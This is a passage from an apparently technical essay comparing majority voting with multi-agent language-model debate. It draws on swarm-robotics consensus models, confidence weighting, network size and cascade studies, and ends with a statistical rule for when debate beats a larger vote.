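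Long transcripts can distort such tests. In Ferreira and colleagues' first runs, some debates filled the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once), leaving no room for an answer. Debate appeared to trail by 1.8 points, but the gap shrank to 0.1 when they reran those cases with a larger window. Limiting reply length has a similar effect. Choi and colleagues allowed 512 tokens per reply. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Convinced Whom?* that this limit would cut off 28% to 50% of replies from Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model.

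In October 2026, Batra and colleagues compared debate with a vote on three first answers and with reflection, in which each agent revised its answer as often as in the debate but never saw its peers' replies. After three rounds of revision, debate scored 1.2 points higher than the vote with Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B, and 0.5 points higher with Llama 3.1 8B, where the difference could be due to chance. The vote used three responses and the debate used twelve, although Batra and colleagues describe the vote as matched for computing budget.

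The drawback of debate was clearer in the comparison with reflection. Debate raised the share of questions on which all three agents gave the same wrong answer, from 6.6% to 9.8% with Qwen and from 11.8% to 19.2% with Llama. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, three agents were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 effective votes after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reflection.

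Much of this agreement looks like copying. Groups that started with a two-to-one split and became unanimous within three rounds settled on the majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time, depending on the language model. The voter model, in which each agent copies a random peer in each round, predicts 78% for three agents over three rounds.

The results most favourable to debate come from *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared a vote of 20 answers with a debate among four agents. With Qwen3-4B, debate averaged 74.8% across eight sets of questions and the vote averaged 71.6%. With OLMo-3-7B, the averages were 60.1% and 58.2%. Most of debate's advantage with Qwen came from one set of 60 moral questions, where debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Without that set, the advantage falls from 3.2 points to 0.8.

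| Study | Models | Answers in the vote | Responses in the debate | Debate minus vote, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 15 | −3.1 |
| Choi and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 15 | −3.1 |
| Ferreira and colleagues | Mixed teams of three | 9 | 9 | −1.0 |
| Ferreira and colleagues | 23 models, each debating copies of itself | 9 | 9 | −0.4 |
| Batra and colleagues | Three models of up to 9 billion parameters | 3 | 12 | +0.5 to +1.2 |
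| Zhao and colleagues | OLMo-3-7B | 20 | 16 | +1.9 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 20 | 16 | +3.2 |

Average scores for voting and debate differ by at most about three points, in either direction, but the gap varies more from question to question. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also found a slight average advantage for debate, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

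### Closing a debate by vote or by consensus

A designer who chooses debate also has to decide how it ends. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) varied only this step of the debate. Under the consensus rules, three agents running Llama 3 8B talked until more than half, more than two thirds or all of them accepted one solution, depending on the rule. Under the voting rules, the agents talked for three rounds and then voted.

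Consensus did better on three tests of knowledge, by 2.8 points on average. Voting did better on three tests of reasoning, by 13.2 points on average, but its advantage ranged from 26.4 points on murder mysteries to 13.1 on reading comprehension and 0.2 on questions that require several steps of inference. Consensus took 1.4 rounds on average and voting took 3.4, so the groups differed in how long they talked as well as in how they decided.

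The model's ability may matter as much as the task. In *L-MAD* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, voting worked better for models with about 8 billion parameters and consensus generally worked better for those with 30 billion or more. The smaller models tended to adopt the first or dominant line of argument even when it was flawed. Most of the evidence against debate comes from small models, so it may understate what current frontier models can do.

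### When a sound reason converts the majority

Language model agents also exchange reasons, so a lone agent with a valid proof can convince any number of peers that check it. The voter model and Choi and colleagues' theorem leave out this exchange of reasons. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* describes a rival theory in which Hu and colleagues treat debate as inference about underlying concepts and prove that it can beat a vote under certain conditions. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a private critique by each agent to Choi and colleagues' model. If each agent's critique tends to support the truth, the agent's chance of being right rises with each round.

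Zhao and colleagues tested whether models respond to the quality of a reason. They took debates in which the agents had proposed both right and wrong answers, then removed every stated answer from the peers' explanations and matched the explanations for length. In all four combinations of model and test, the odds of the right answer were at least seven times higher when a model read the correct explanation than when it read the wrong one. Models can therefore respond to the content of an argument as well as to the number of peers who support it.

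Batra and colleagues also found that a peer influences an agent more through its reasoning than through its stated answer. Reasoning accounted for 69% of the influence with Qwen3.5-9B and 60% with Gemma-4-E4B, and the answer accounted for the rest. But a persuasive explanation may be wrong, so this influence can move an agent toward either a right or a wrong answer.

Whether good reasons make debate worthwhile depends on how often there is something to correct. Zhao and colleagues split the gain over a vote into three parts:

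gain = HR + MI − VL

| Share of all questions | What debate does with them |
|---|---|
| H: the vote is wrong, but at least one agent is right | Recovers a share R |
| M: no agent is right at first | Finds the right answer on a share I |
| V: the vote is right | Spoils a share L |

In the nine-agent example with independent errors, the vote is right on 98% of questions and H is about 2%. Debate that recovered all of the questions in H would still gain nothing overall if it spoiled 2% of the vote's right answers. With the shared misconception, H is 12.7% and V is 85.2%. If debate recovers a third of the questions in H, it gains 4.2 points and can spoil almost 5% of the vote's right answers before that gain is gone. Exchanging reasons is therefore most useful when the vote fails because of an error that many agents share but at least one avoids.

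Debates between real language models fairly often end with only a minority holding the right answer. In *Minority Sentinel*, three agents from different developers debated 1,754 questions. The final majority was right on 74.3% of them, and a minority had the right answer on another 10.0%.

Debate recovers only some of the right answers that a single vote misses, and it can eliminate the rest. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, four slightly altered copies of Qwen3-4B answered 300 exam questions. At first, at least one agent was right on 84.0% of the questions, and the vote was right on 72.3%. After five rounds of debate, both figures were 76.3%, so no agent still held a right answer that the vote missed.

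Debate may help most where an answer is easier to check than to find. The controlled test supports this as a mechanism, but the results by task support it only in part. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, debate beat the vote by 3.2 points with Qwen3-4B and 3.8 with OLMo-3-7B. With Qwen3.5-9B, Batra and colleagues found a 15-point gain on questions from academic subjects and little or no gain elsewhere.

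The agents have less to check on CommonsenseQA. One question asks what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, and no calculation can settle the choice between options such as "wearing out" and "falling apart". Debate did worse than voting on this benchmark in tests by Wynn and colleagues and by Ferreira and colleagues. Choi and colleagues found that debate did worse with Llama but better with Qwen2.5-7B.

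Mathematics fits the pattern less well. Its answers are often easy to check, yet on MATH500, a set of competition problems, the vote beat debate by 0.7 points with Qwen3-4B and 3.0 with OLMo-3-7B. This is probably partly because wrong answers to such problems often differ from each other, so a vote already finds the right one. OLMo's groups also failed to use some right answers that a minority had proposed. Debate therefore needs agents that can recognise a sound argument, as well as questions on which a majority tends to make the same error.

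### A decision rule

A designer should start with a single vote among agents that answer independently, and use any spare budget to collect more answers until they stop helping. Debate is worth testing if the vote is often wrong on questions with known answers even though at least one agent is right, and if the agents can check one another's arguments by redoing a calculation, running code or consulting a source.

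The test should use a single exchange followed by a vote, since later rounds rarely add much. For nine agents, this takes 18 responses, so the comparison should be a vote of 17 or 19 independent answers. The designer counts the questions that debate gets right and the larger vote gets wrong (F), and those where the reverse happens (B). If the two methods are equally good, F − B has a standard error of about √(F + B), so a sensible rule is to adopt debate only if

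F − B > 2√(F + B)

For example, if debate fixes 24 questions and breaks 9, the difference is 15 and the threshold is 11.5, so debate passes. If it fixes 14 and breaks 9, the difference is 5 and the threshold is 9.6, so the designer should keep the vote. Methods that give right answers more influence, such as the use of confidence in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), should have to pass the same test.

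Without labelled questions, the vote is the safer choice because it takes less computation and keeps the agents' errors more independent. Disagreement among the first answers is not enough reason to start a debate. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, a program given only the results of a three-way vote could identify questions on which debate was safe but not those on which it would help.

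A designer who uses debate should still judge the panel's confidence from the agents' first answers, because nine agents that agree after reading one another's answers may provide little more evidence than one agent.

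## Giving better-supported answers more influence

When agents copy random peers, right and wrong answers spread equally well, so the group gets no more accurate on average. Robot swarms avoid this by making robots more likely to hear about the better option. A language model debate can try the same by giving some answers more weight, but this helps only if the right answers get the extra weight.

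### Advertising in proportion to quality

*Self-Organized Collective Decision Making* (Valentini, Hamann and Dorigo, 2014) introduced the weighted voter model. In this model, robots copy random neighbours but advertise for a time proportional to the quality they measured, as in the floor task. The simulated robots choose between two sites on either side of a central nest, and return to the nest to advertise after each survey. Honeybees, which dance longer for better nest sites, inspired the design.

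The advertising is separate from the update rule, so *Efficient Decision-Making in a Self-Organizing Robot Swarm* (Valentini, Hamann and Dorigo, 2015) could replace copying with the majority rule without changing the advertising.

In the equations for an infinitely large swarm, the better site always wins as long as some robots advertise it at the start. Small swarms depend more on luck. In simulations with site qualities of 1 and 0.875, a swarm of ten chose the better site only slightly more often than its initial share of support, while much larger swarms chose it almost every time when initial support was evenly split.

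Valentini and colleagues tested 100 real robots choosing between two sites, one twice as good as the other, with half the robots initially favoring each. A large majority supported the better site by the end of every 90-minute run. However, beacons at each site broadcast its quality, so the robots didn't have to judge it themselves.

### What one round of weighting does

Let x be the share of the group that holds option a, and let q_a and q_b be the advertising weights of the two options. Messages for a are then proportional to x·q_a, and messages for b to (1 − x)·q_b. If every agent copies one random message, the expected share holding a in the next round is the share of messages for a:

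x' = x·q_a / (x·q_a + (1 − x)·q_b)

With equal weights, x' equals x, as in the ordinary voter model. If a is the right answer, 80% of the agents hold it, and it carries twice the weight of the wrong answer, its new share is 1.6 / (1.6 + 0.2) = 0.89.

| Share of right answers before the round | If right answers carry twice the weight | If wrong answers carry twice the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
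| 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

Dividing x' by 1 − x' shows that each round multiplies the odds of the right answer by r = q_a / q_b. With r = 2, a 20% minority holding the right answer grows to 33%, 50% and then 67% in three rounds, although it would have lost a plain vote at the start. With r = ½, an 80% majority holding the right answer shrinks to 33% in three rounds.

Chance matters more in a group of nine. Suppose one agent updates at a time and copies a random message from all those on the air, including its own. The number of right agents is then r times as likely to rise by one as to fall by one. If k of N agents start out right, the chance that the group ends up unanimous and right is

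(1 − r^−k) / (1 − r^−N)

Averaging this over the possible values of k gives the following accuracies for the nine-agent example.

| Answers that carry twice the weight | Independent errors | Shared misconception |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Right answers, on every question | 99% | 94% |
| Right answers on ordinary questions, wrong answers on misleading ones | Does not apply | 85% |
| Wrong answers, on every question | 39% | 55% |
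| Plain vote without copying, for comparison | 98% | 85% |

If the agents' errors are independent, the majority vote is already so accurate that weighting barely improves it. Good weights beat the vote by nine points when the agents share a misconception, because they can overturn a wrong majority. That advantage disappears if the agents give more weight to the misconception on the misleading questions.

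### Protecting right answers during a debate

Choi and colleagues tried to make debates more accurate by making agents less likely to abandon right answers. To find out how much this could help, they used the answer key to make any agent that gave the right answer keep it in all later rounds. Real users have no answer key, so two other versions used the previous round's majority answer instead. In the "Conformist" version, an agent that agreed with the majority kept its answer. In the "Follower" version, each agent adopted the majority answer with 30% probability and otherwise answered as usual.

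Plain debate among five copies of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 70.8% over the seven benchmarks after five rounds. The Conformist version averaged 75.2% and the Follower version 75.8%, but a vote on the first answers scored 76.9%. Following the majority can limit the damage from debate, but it adds no evidence about which answer is right, so it can do little to correct a majority that starts out wrong.

The version with the answer key averaged 82.9%, which shows how much a debate could gain from perfect protection. However, the method also gives each wrong agent several more attempts and keeps only the successful ones.

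### Training agents to state and use confidence

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu and colleagues trained agents to attach a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each answer and to consider their peers' scores when revising. They also changed Choi and colleagues' model of debate, in which an agent adds 1 to an option's weight for each answer it sees. In the new version, the agent adds the confidence attached to the answer. Take an agent with total weight A that is right with probability p. If it receives a total confidence of C, of which a share s is attached to right answers, its new probability of being right is

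p' = (A·p + C·s) / (A + C)

The new probability lies between p and s. If right answers tend to come with more confidence than wrong ones, s is higher than p on average, and the agent's expected accuracy rises. The process is then a submartingale, which means its expected next value is at least as high as its current one.

In the nine-agent example with starting weights of 4 and 1, one round raises each agent's expected accuracy from 80% to about 85% if right answers have a confidence of 1 and wrong answers have 0.5. If those confidence values are reversed, expected accuracy falls to about 74%.

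Like the original theorem, this one is about the average agent, so it does not prove that debate beats a vote. It also requires right answers to attract more confidence than wrong ones on the question under debate. Agents can meet that condition on average across a test but fail it on the misleading questions.

To train the agents, Zhu and colleagues rewarded each stated confidence in proportion to

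z·log(w) + (1 − z)·log(1 − w)

where w is the confidence rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Exaggeration lowers the reward. An agent that is right 70% of the time earns −0.61 on average if it states 0.7, and −0.76 if it states 0.9. A further stage of training also rewarded right answers after revision. During this stage the agents began to give bare answers without discussing their peers' reasoning, so the researchers added a reward for expressions such as "I agree" and "convinced".

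Before training, Qwen2.5-7B gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one 58% of the time on a set of hard questions, counting ties as half. Chance would give 50%. Training raised this to 75% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 64% to 76% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Weighting, like voting, cannot select an answer that no agent gives, so Zhu and colleagues also tried starting debates with more varied answers. They sampled ten answers and kept five, choosing them to include as many different answers as possible. The share of questions with at least one right answer among the five rose from 79% to 91% with Qwen and from 74% to 90% with Llama.

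This selection discards how many votes each answer received. Suppose six of the ten answers are right and the other four are wrong in different ways. The method keeps one copy of each distinct answer, so the share of right answers drops from 60% to 20%, and the debate then has to make up the loss.

The two methods gave these average scores over six benchmarks: GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag, MMLU, GPQA and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

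| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Vote on first answers | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Debate with diverse starting answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Debate with both | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Diverse starting answers alone scored about two points below the vote on the full MMLU exam with each model. Trained confidence was more dependable, and it also beat the vote on two tests that were not part of the training. The gains on GPQA were 1.5 points for Qwen and 6.2 for Llama, and the gains on ARC-Challenge were 3.1 points for Qwen and 5.0 for Llama.

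Some of the improvement could have come from training in general, so Zhu and colleagues trained other agents to pick the best answer without using confidence, and started their debates with diverse answers too. With Qwen, these agents averaged 2.0 points less than the agents that used confidence, and with Llama 0.9 less, so confidence seems to have contributed. But the vote used only five responses and the debates at least 25, so a larger vote might have closed part of the gap between voting and debate.

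### When confidence points the wrong way

Without special training, a model's stated confidence can be almost useless as a weight. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) asked teams of ten agents for confidence scores from 0 to 100. Before any discussion, 78% to 96% of the scores were exactly 100, depending on the model. Qwen2.5-7B's average score was 99.1 when it was right and 97.6 when it was wrong. With these weights, the one-step formula raises a share of 80% only to 80.2%.

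Debate reduced this difference further. On difficult MMLU subjects, Qwen's confidence was 4.2 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones after three rounds in which agents revised alone, but only 1.4 points higher after three rounds of debate. The other two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral-3-8B, showed the same pattern. In the worst case, Ministral agents debating mathematics problems reported an average confidence of 98 when only 14% of the agents were right.

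Confidence scores are also harder to compare in mixed panels, because a 90 from one model may mean something different from a 90 from another. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, paired GPT-4o-mini with a Phi model and found that raw scores often failed to favour the agent that was right. Even after one form of calibration, GPT-4o-mini's confidence was well below Phi's on questions where only GPT-4o-mini had the right answer, so weighting by those scores would have favoured the wrong agent.

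*Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) describes systems that use confidence to decide whether to hold a debate. These systems have the same weakness, since an overconfident panel would skip the debates it most needs.

Agreement between agents depends heavily on the prompt, which complicates using it to weight answers instead. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling on political and social questions. Agents told to be friendly strongly agreed with a peer in 71% to 96% of replies, compared with 10% to 19% for agents told to be hostile. Yet over a whole debate, agents ended with the option they had started with in at least 92% of comparisons. The questions had no right answers, so the study could not measure accuracy, but it shows that expressed agreement can change a great deal while the answers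 stay the same.

A shared misconception is harder to detect, because confidence can look reliable on average. Suppose the nine agents give right answers twice the weight of wrong ones on ordinary questions, but give wrong answers twice the weight of right ones on misleading questions. Right answers then average a weight of 1.96 across all questions, and wrong answers 1.60, so the scheme would look sound to anyone who checked only the averages. But on the misleading questions, one round of weighted copying would cut the share of right answers from 20% to 11%.

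Fluent arguments can also raise confidence without adding evidence. Zhu and colleagues describe a debate about which phase the Moon is in when it sets at noon. The correct answer is third quarter. One agent had answered "full" with a confidence of 3 out of 10. Only one of its four peers had chosen third quarter, with a confidence of 2. The agent called that peer's reasoning "particularly strong", switched to third quarter and raised its confidence to 8.

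The new answer was right, but the peer's argument began with the false claim that the Moon was on the opposite side of the Earth from the Sun, where it would be full. An agent that accepts such an argument could just as easily accept one for a wrong answer, and its peers would then see that answer with a confidence of 8.

Confidence does not always decide the outcome, though. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 debated questions about cause and effect. More confident arguments persuaded more often, but in 577 cases a peer corrected a wrong first answer given with over 90% confidence. The study could not establish whether the models responded to the confidence scores or to better arguments.

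### Measuring again between rounds

In the weighted voter model, a robot that copies another robot's choice of site surveys the site itself before advertising it. How strongly it advertises the site depends on its own measurement rather than the other robot's, which keeps one bad reading from spreading.

Suppose 80 of 100 robots support the better site with a weight of 1, and 20 support the worse one, whose correct weight is 0.5. One of the 20 has a faulty reading and advertises with a weight of 2. If every robot that copies it inherits that weight, the ratio of robots with the inflated weight to supporters of the better site doubles each round. Ignoring chance, robots with the inflated weight make up 61% of the swarm after seven rounds. If each new recruit instead measures the site itself, it advertises with a weight of about 0.5, and support for the worse site shrinks.

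Fresh measurements also average out random noise. In 2014 simulations, Valentini and colleagues gave the sites nearly equal qualities, 1 and 0.97, and added errors with a standard deviation of up to 0.2 to each survey. The swarm chose the better site about as often as it did without noise. The errors averaged zero, unlike those caused by a fault that every sensor shares.

In an ordinary debate, an agent states its new confidence just after reading its peers' arguments, without first checking the answer for itself. A designer can require an agent that switches answers to make this check before the new answer gains any weight. The agent could run code, consult a source or solve the problem again without seeing its peers' replies.

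Some evidence suggests that agents do better after revising their answers alone. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests on a set of hard arithmetic word problems, at least one of ten Qwen agents was right at first on only 39.7% of the problems, so a vote on those first answers could not have scored higher. After the agents revised their answers twice without seeing their peers' answers, a vote scored 61.0%. Debate scored 58.8% and used more than three times as many tokens.

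Revising alone matched or beat debate for all three models on both sets of questions, though the differences for Llama could be due to chance. The agents saw their own previous answers, so their second attempts were not fully independent of their first. The extra space for working probably helped too, since each reply on the arithmetic problems was limited to 350 tokens.

A designer can also have the model solve the problem many times in isolation and weight each answer by the share of attempts that produce it. In Zhu and colleagues' calibration tests, a score based on repeated sampling ranked right answers above wrong ones about 85% of the time, compared with about 75% for trained confidence. Repeated sampling is also closer to how a robot sets its advertising time.

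But this method fails on misconceptions. On the ordinary questions in the nine-agent example, fresh attempts are right 90.6% of the time, and one round of weighting raises the share of right answers to 98.9%. On misleading questions, fresh attempts are right only 20% of the time, and weighting lowers the share to 6%. Like voting, weighting reduces careless errors but makes errors that come from training more common.

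Checking answers with code or outside sources can work better, provided these do not contain the same error. Suppose each agent writes its own test of its answer, and the tests pass 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If only passing answers count, a right answer carries three times the weight of a wrong one on average. If 20% of agents start with the right answer, that share would grow to about 43% after one round and 69% after two. The tests must differ between agents, because rerunning one flawed test is like a robot measuring the same tile twice.

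Independent work also allows an answer to appear that no member holds yet. March-Pons, Múgica and colleagues (2023), in *Honeybee-like collective decision making in a Kilobot swarm*, programmed up to 35 small robots with a model of scouting bees. A bee that is not advertising starts to advertise site j with probability

(1 − λ)·π_j + λ·f_j

Here π_j is the chance of discovering site j alone, f_j is the share of bees already advertising it, and λ sets how much the bees rely on one another. If λ is 1, a site without supporters can never gain any. If λ is 0.5 and π_j is 0.2, each idle bee still has a 10% chance per step of finding such a site. A debate can include the same safeguard by having some agents answer again each round without reading the others' answers.

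The most informative test of weights from any source uses labelled questions that the plain vote gets wrong. If right answers do not receive more weight than wrong ones on those questions, the weights are unlikely to improve on the vote, even if they look well calibrated on other questions.

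## Choosing how many peers each agent sees and when to stop

If agents influence one another, the designer also has to decide how many peers each agent hears and how long the exchange lasts. Swarm engineers have found that a group decides faster when each robot hears more peers, but can be less accurate.

### One hundred robots and two sites

Valentini and colleagues measured this effect in an experiment with 100 real robots and two sites, one twice as good as the other. The robots, each 3.3 cm across, started in a central nest one metre square. Each robot surveyed a site for about six minutes, then advertised in the nest. It advertised for 8.4 minutes on average if it supported the better site and half as long if it supported the worse one. In its last three seconds in the nest, it recorded its neighbours' opinions, added its own and adopted the majority opinion.

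The researchers capped this group of opinions at 5 in ten runs and at 25 in another ten, but robots rarely had enough neighbours in range to reach the larger cap. In extra runs that logged group sizes, the groups averaged 4.4 opinions with the smaller cap and 8.6 with the larger one, so the experiment actually compared about four opinions with about nine.

It took about 66 to 80 minutes for 90% of the robots to support the better site with the small cap, and 55 to 69 minutes with the large cap. These ranges overlap, and the difference in speed only just reached statistical significance. The better site won every run, so the robots were faster with the large cap but no less accurate. They almost never reached full agreement, partly because some had flat batteries or stuck motors and could no longer change their opinion.

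Valentini and colleagues found the loss of accuracy in the models, where they could vary the starting split. As opinion groups grew, the better site needed more initial support to win. The gain in speed also shrank, with an increase from 9 opinions to 17 helping only about half as much as an increase from 5 to 9. Groups with an even number of opinions were less accurate than groups with one more or one fewer.

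In the models, the majority rule was 1.9 times as fast as copying one random neighbour, and equally accurate, under the conditions of the robot experiment. It was up to 20 times as fast when the two sites were almost equally good. Copying was generally more accurate if the better site started with less than half the support. The real swarm took about three times as long as the equations predicted, so these results are a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size.

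### How a majority feeds on itself

Suppose each agent in a large group adopts the majority opinion among three random peers. If a share x of the group is right, all three peers are right with probability x³, and exactly two are right with probability 3x²(1 − x). The share of right agents in the next round is therefore

x' = x³ + 3x²(1 − x)

A share of 0.80 rises to 0.90 and then 0.97, while a share of 0.40 falls to 0.35 and then 0.28. The rule increases the share of whichever side starts ahead. Copying a single peer would leave both shares unchanged on average.

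Larger samples amplify a lead more. They also make it harder for a better option to recover from a poor start, even if its supporters advertise for twice as long. The last column of this table combines the majority rule with that doubled advertising time.

| Random peers each agent hears | Growth of a small lead per round, equal advertising | Initial support the better option needs, double advertising |
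|---|---|---|
| 1 (copying) | None | Any |
| 3 | 1.5 times | 12% |
| 5 | 1.9 times | 19% |
| 9 | 2.5 times | 24% |
| Very many | Without limit | 33% |

Every extra message for the better option gives it a chance to spread when agents copy one another, but under the majority rule those messages matter only if they change the majority in some agent's sample. A small minority seldom does this when samples are large.

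Reina, Njougouo and colleagues (2023), in *Studying speed-accuracy trade-offs in best-of-n collective decision-making*, put both rules into one equation. If a share x of the messages oppose an agent's opinion, and x is at most one half, the agent switches with probability

½ − ½(1 − 2x)^α

The number α measures how roughly the agent tallies its peers' opinions. At α = 0 the agent always follows the majority, and at α = 1 it copies a random peer. When 40% of the messages disagree with the agent, it never switches at α = 0, but it switches 28% of the time at α = 0.5, 40% at α = 1 and 48% at α = 2.

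Q is the quality of the worse option divided by that of the better one. In a large group, the better option wins from any starting split if α is between Q and 1/Q. Below Q, the group can settle on either option, and above 1/Q it never agrees. In simulations with Q = 0.9 and 500 agents, only 100 of whom initially held the better opinion, the group became unanimous for the worse one whenever α was below 0.9. In the model, groups with sparser networks also decide more slowly but more accurately.

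These results depend on agents that favour the better option sending more messages. Without that advantage, slow copying does not favour the right answer, and in the nine-agent example it does worse than a single vote. A designer should therefore slow down a debate only if the agents can use the time to gather evidence, or if tested weights favour right answers.

### When the facts change

A swarm may also need to abandon a decision that was right when the robots made it. The University of Sheffield's *Less chat can help robots make better decisions* gives the example of robots that monitor a forest fire and would have to respond when it changes direction.

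In *When less is more*, Talamali, Saha and colleagues (2021) studied this problem with mathematical models, simulations and 50 real robots. With each of several behaviours based on copying, the swarm adapted better when each robot had fewer communication links. It made no difference whether the links were few because messages had a short range or because the robots were spread thinly.

The likely reason is that the first robot to find a better option is surrounded by supporters of the old one. If it hears from the whole swarm, it will probably return to the old opinion before it recruits anyone. With only a few neighbours, it has more time to recruit them. Talamali and colleagues conclude that local communication helps a swarm use new information that only a minority has observed.

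A language model agent is in a similar position when it finds a document that contradicts the panel's answer. Wynn and colleagues found that agents are most likely to abandon a right answer when no peer agrees with them. Showing the document to two peers before showing it to all eight would give it a better chance of changing the panel's answer, but this is an inference from robot research that a designer would need to test.

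### Sparse networks of language model agents

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) measured how the number of peers affects how quickly agents agree. Their agents played the naming game, in which two agents meet, each picks one of two words, and both score if the words match. Each agent remembered its last five meetings. Querying language models for every meeting would have cost too much, so the researchers used choice probabilities recorded earlier from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4.

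Populations of 10,000 agents using QwQ's probabilities took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long to agree when each agent had four possible partners as when any agent could meet any other, depending on the pair of words. With 16 partners per agent, they took at most 1.8 times as long, and with 256, at most 1.05 times. GPT-4o and Phi-4 showed the same trend. A network with far fewer links can therefore keep most of the speed of a full one.

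Agents take longer to agree when their partners are fixed, because neighbours can settle on a different word from the rest of the population. On a network where a few agents had many links, redrawing the links before every meeting cut the median time to consensus by 14%, and by 45% in the ten slowest cases.

Llama did not follow the trend. For the words "young" and "old", populations of 1,000 or more never agreed when any agent could meet any other, but always agreed when each agent had four fixed partners. Limiting agents to four partners stopped working when the partners kept changing. For "more" and "less", 200 agents took an average of 87 rounds to agree when each had four fixed partners, and about 189,000 rounds when any agent could meet any other.

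The network can also affect which word wins. With GPT-4o's probabilities and 10,000 agents, "she" beat "he" in every run on the full network, but "he" won 95% of runs when each agent had four partners. Such reversals occurred in only two of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus. Neither word is right in this game, so the experiment doesn't measure accuracy. In a panel of nine, agents usually agree quickly, and the bigger danger is that they agree too early.

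### Early answers and cascades

Agents that answer one after another can agree before most of them have contributed anything. Suppose our nine agents answer in turn, each seeing all the earlier answers. Each gives its own answer until one option leads by two, and every later agent then repeats the leading answer. This policy is reasonable for each agent, because its own answer, which is right 80% of the time, cannot outweigh a lead of two.

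On 68% of questions, the first two agents agree and the other seven add no information, so the panel is unanimous. If the agents answered separately, it would be unanimous on 13%. The panel is right 94% of the time, compared with 98% for separate answers. Of its unanimous answers, 6% are wrong, whereas nine agents with separate answers and independent errors would almost never be unanimous and wrong.

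A run of decisions that follow earlier ones in this way is called a cascade. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models for cascades using 48 newly generated songs. Each agent saw the titles, chose four songs, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, 1,440 agents did this without information about other agents. Another 16 groups of 720 agents saw how many recommendations each song had already received, and in half of these groups the most recommended songs also came first in the list.

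Seeing the counts moved recommendations away from the agents' independent judgement in all 13 models. When songs were listed by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal did in every model. Parallel groups running the same model produced different hits.

Stronger models generally herded less. With popular songs listed first, GPT-5 moved about as far from its independent choices as people did in Music Lab, a similar experiment from 2006, while Gemma 3 4B moved more than eight times as far. But people's later choices corrected early accidents in 15 of 16 groups, while the language models showed no reliable correction. The comparison is rough because the people listened to different songs and downloaded them, whereas the models recommended them. Letting agents assess 12 songs instead of four reduced the herding, which suggests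 wider independent checking helps.

### Losing variety over several rounds

Agents that all answer privately at first can still converge soon after they start talking. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, had 25 agents discuss abortion, climate policy, immigration and politics for ten rounds. The agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B or Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers assigned them roles and opening views, with equal numbers on each side. Another model scored each reply from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly for), and the researchers tracked the variance of these scores.

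Some of the variance disappears without any discussion. When agents saw only their own earlier replies, it fell by 44% on average, with nearly all of the drop in the second round. In groups, it fell by 86% when every agent read all the others, by 82% in a network of two communities, and by 70% when each agent read about six peers, mostly its neighbours on a ring. The group variance had typically halved by the third round.

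In 53 of 108 group runs, every agent that still held a view ended on the same side, and the average view in the groups became more extreme. These questions have no agreed right answer, so the loss of variety is not evidence of error. But it means that after ten rounds, 25 agents provide much less independent judgement than at the start.

Fadel and colleagues tried three changes to the prompts and procedure. The first had each agent write a private reply as well as a public one. The second removed names, merged repeated arguments, and accepted a change of view only if it held when the arguments were reordered. The third made agents reason from their assigned roles. All three preserved some variety, but mostly delayed its loss by about one round. A private channel during debate is therefore weak protection, and a designer also needs to save the answers agents gave before the debate began.

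### A threshold for biased agreement

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, offers an equation for when a small shared preference takes over a group:

m' = tanh[(λzm + h) / T]

As before, m is the margin between the two camps and m' is its expected value in the next round. Conformity, λ, is the pull of one peer's answer, z is the number of visible peers, h is the agents' own leaning and T is noise. Okawa varied the noise through the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The equation has the same form as De Marzo and colleagues' curve, with β replaced by λz/T, so the threshold of β = 1 becomes λz/T = 1.

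Agents with λ = 0.2, T = 1 and h = 0.1 each pick the favoured option 55% of the time when alone. In a large group where each agent sees four peers, λz/T is 0.8 and about 70% of the agents end up with that option. With eight peers, λz/T is 1.6 and about 96% do.

In groups as small as those in most debates, the change around the threshold is gradual. Okawa tested ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents choosing investments and six GPT-3.5 agents judging replies, and the results were consistent with this. At a temperature of 0.1, the investment agents converged on American shares and the judges on replies written by GPT-3.5, both within one or two exchanges. Higher temperatures weakened the bias and improved the results on both tasks, although more randomness could make answers worse when they need a long exact calculation.

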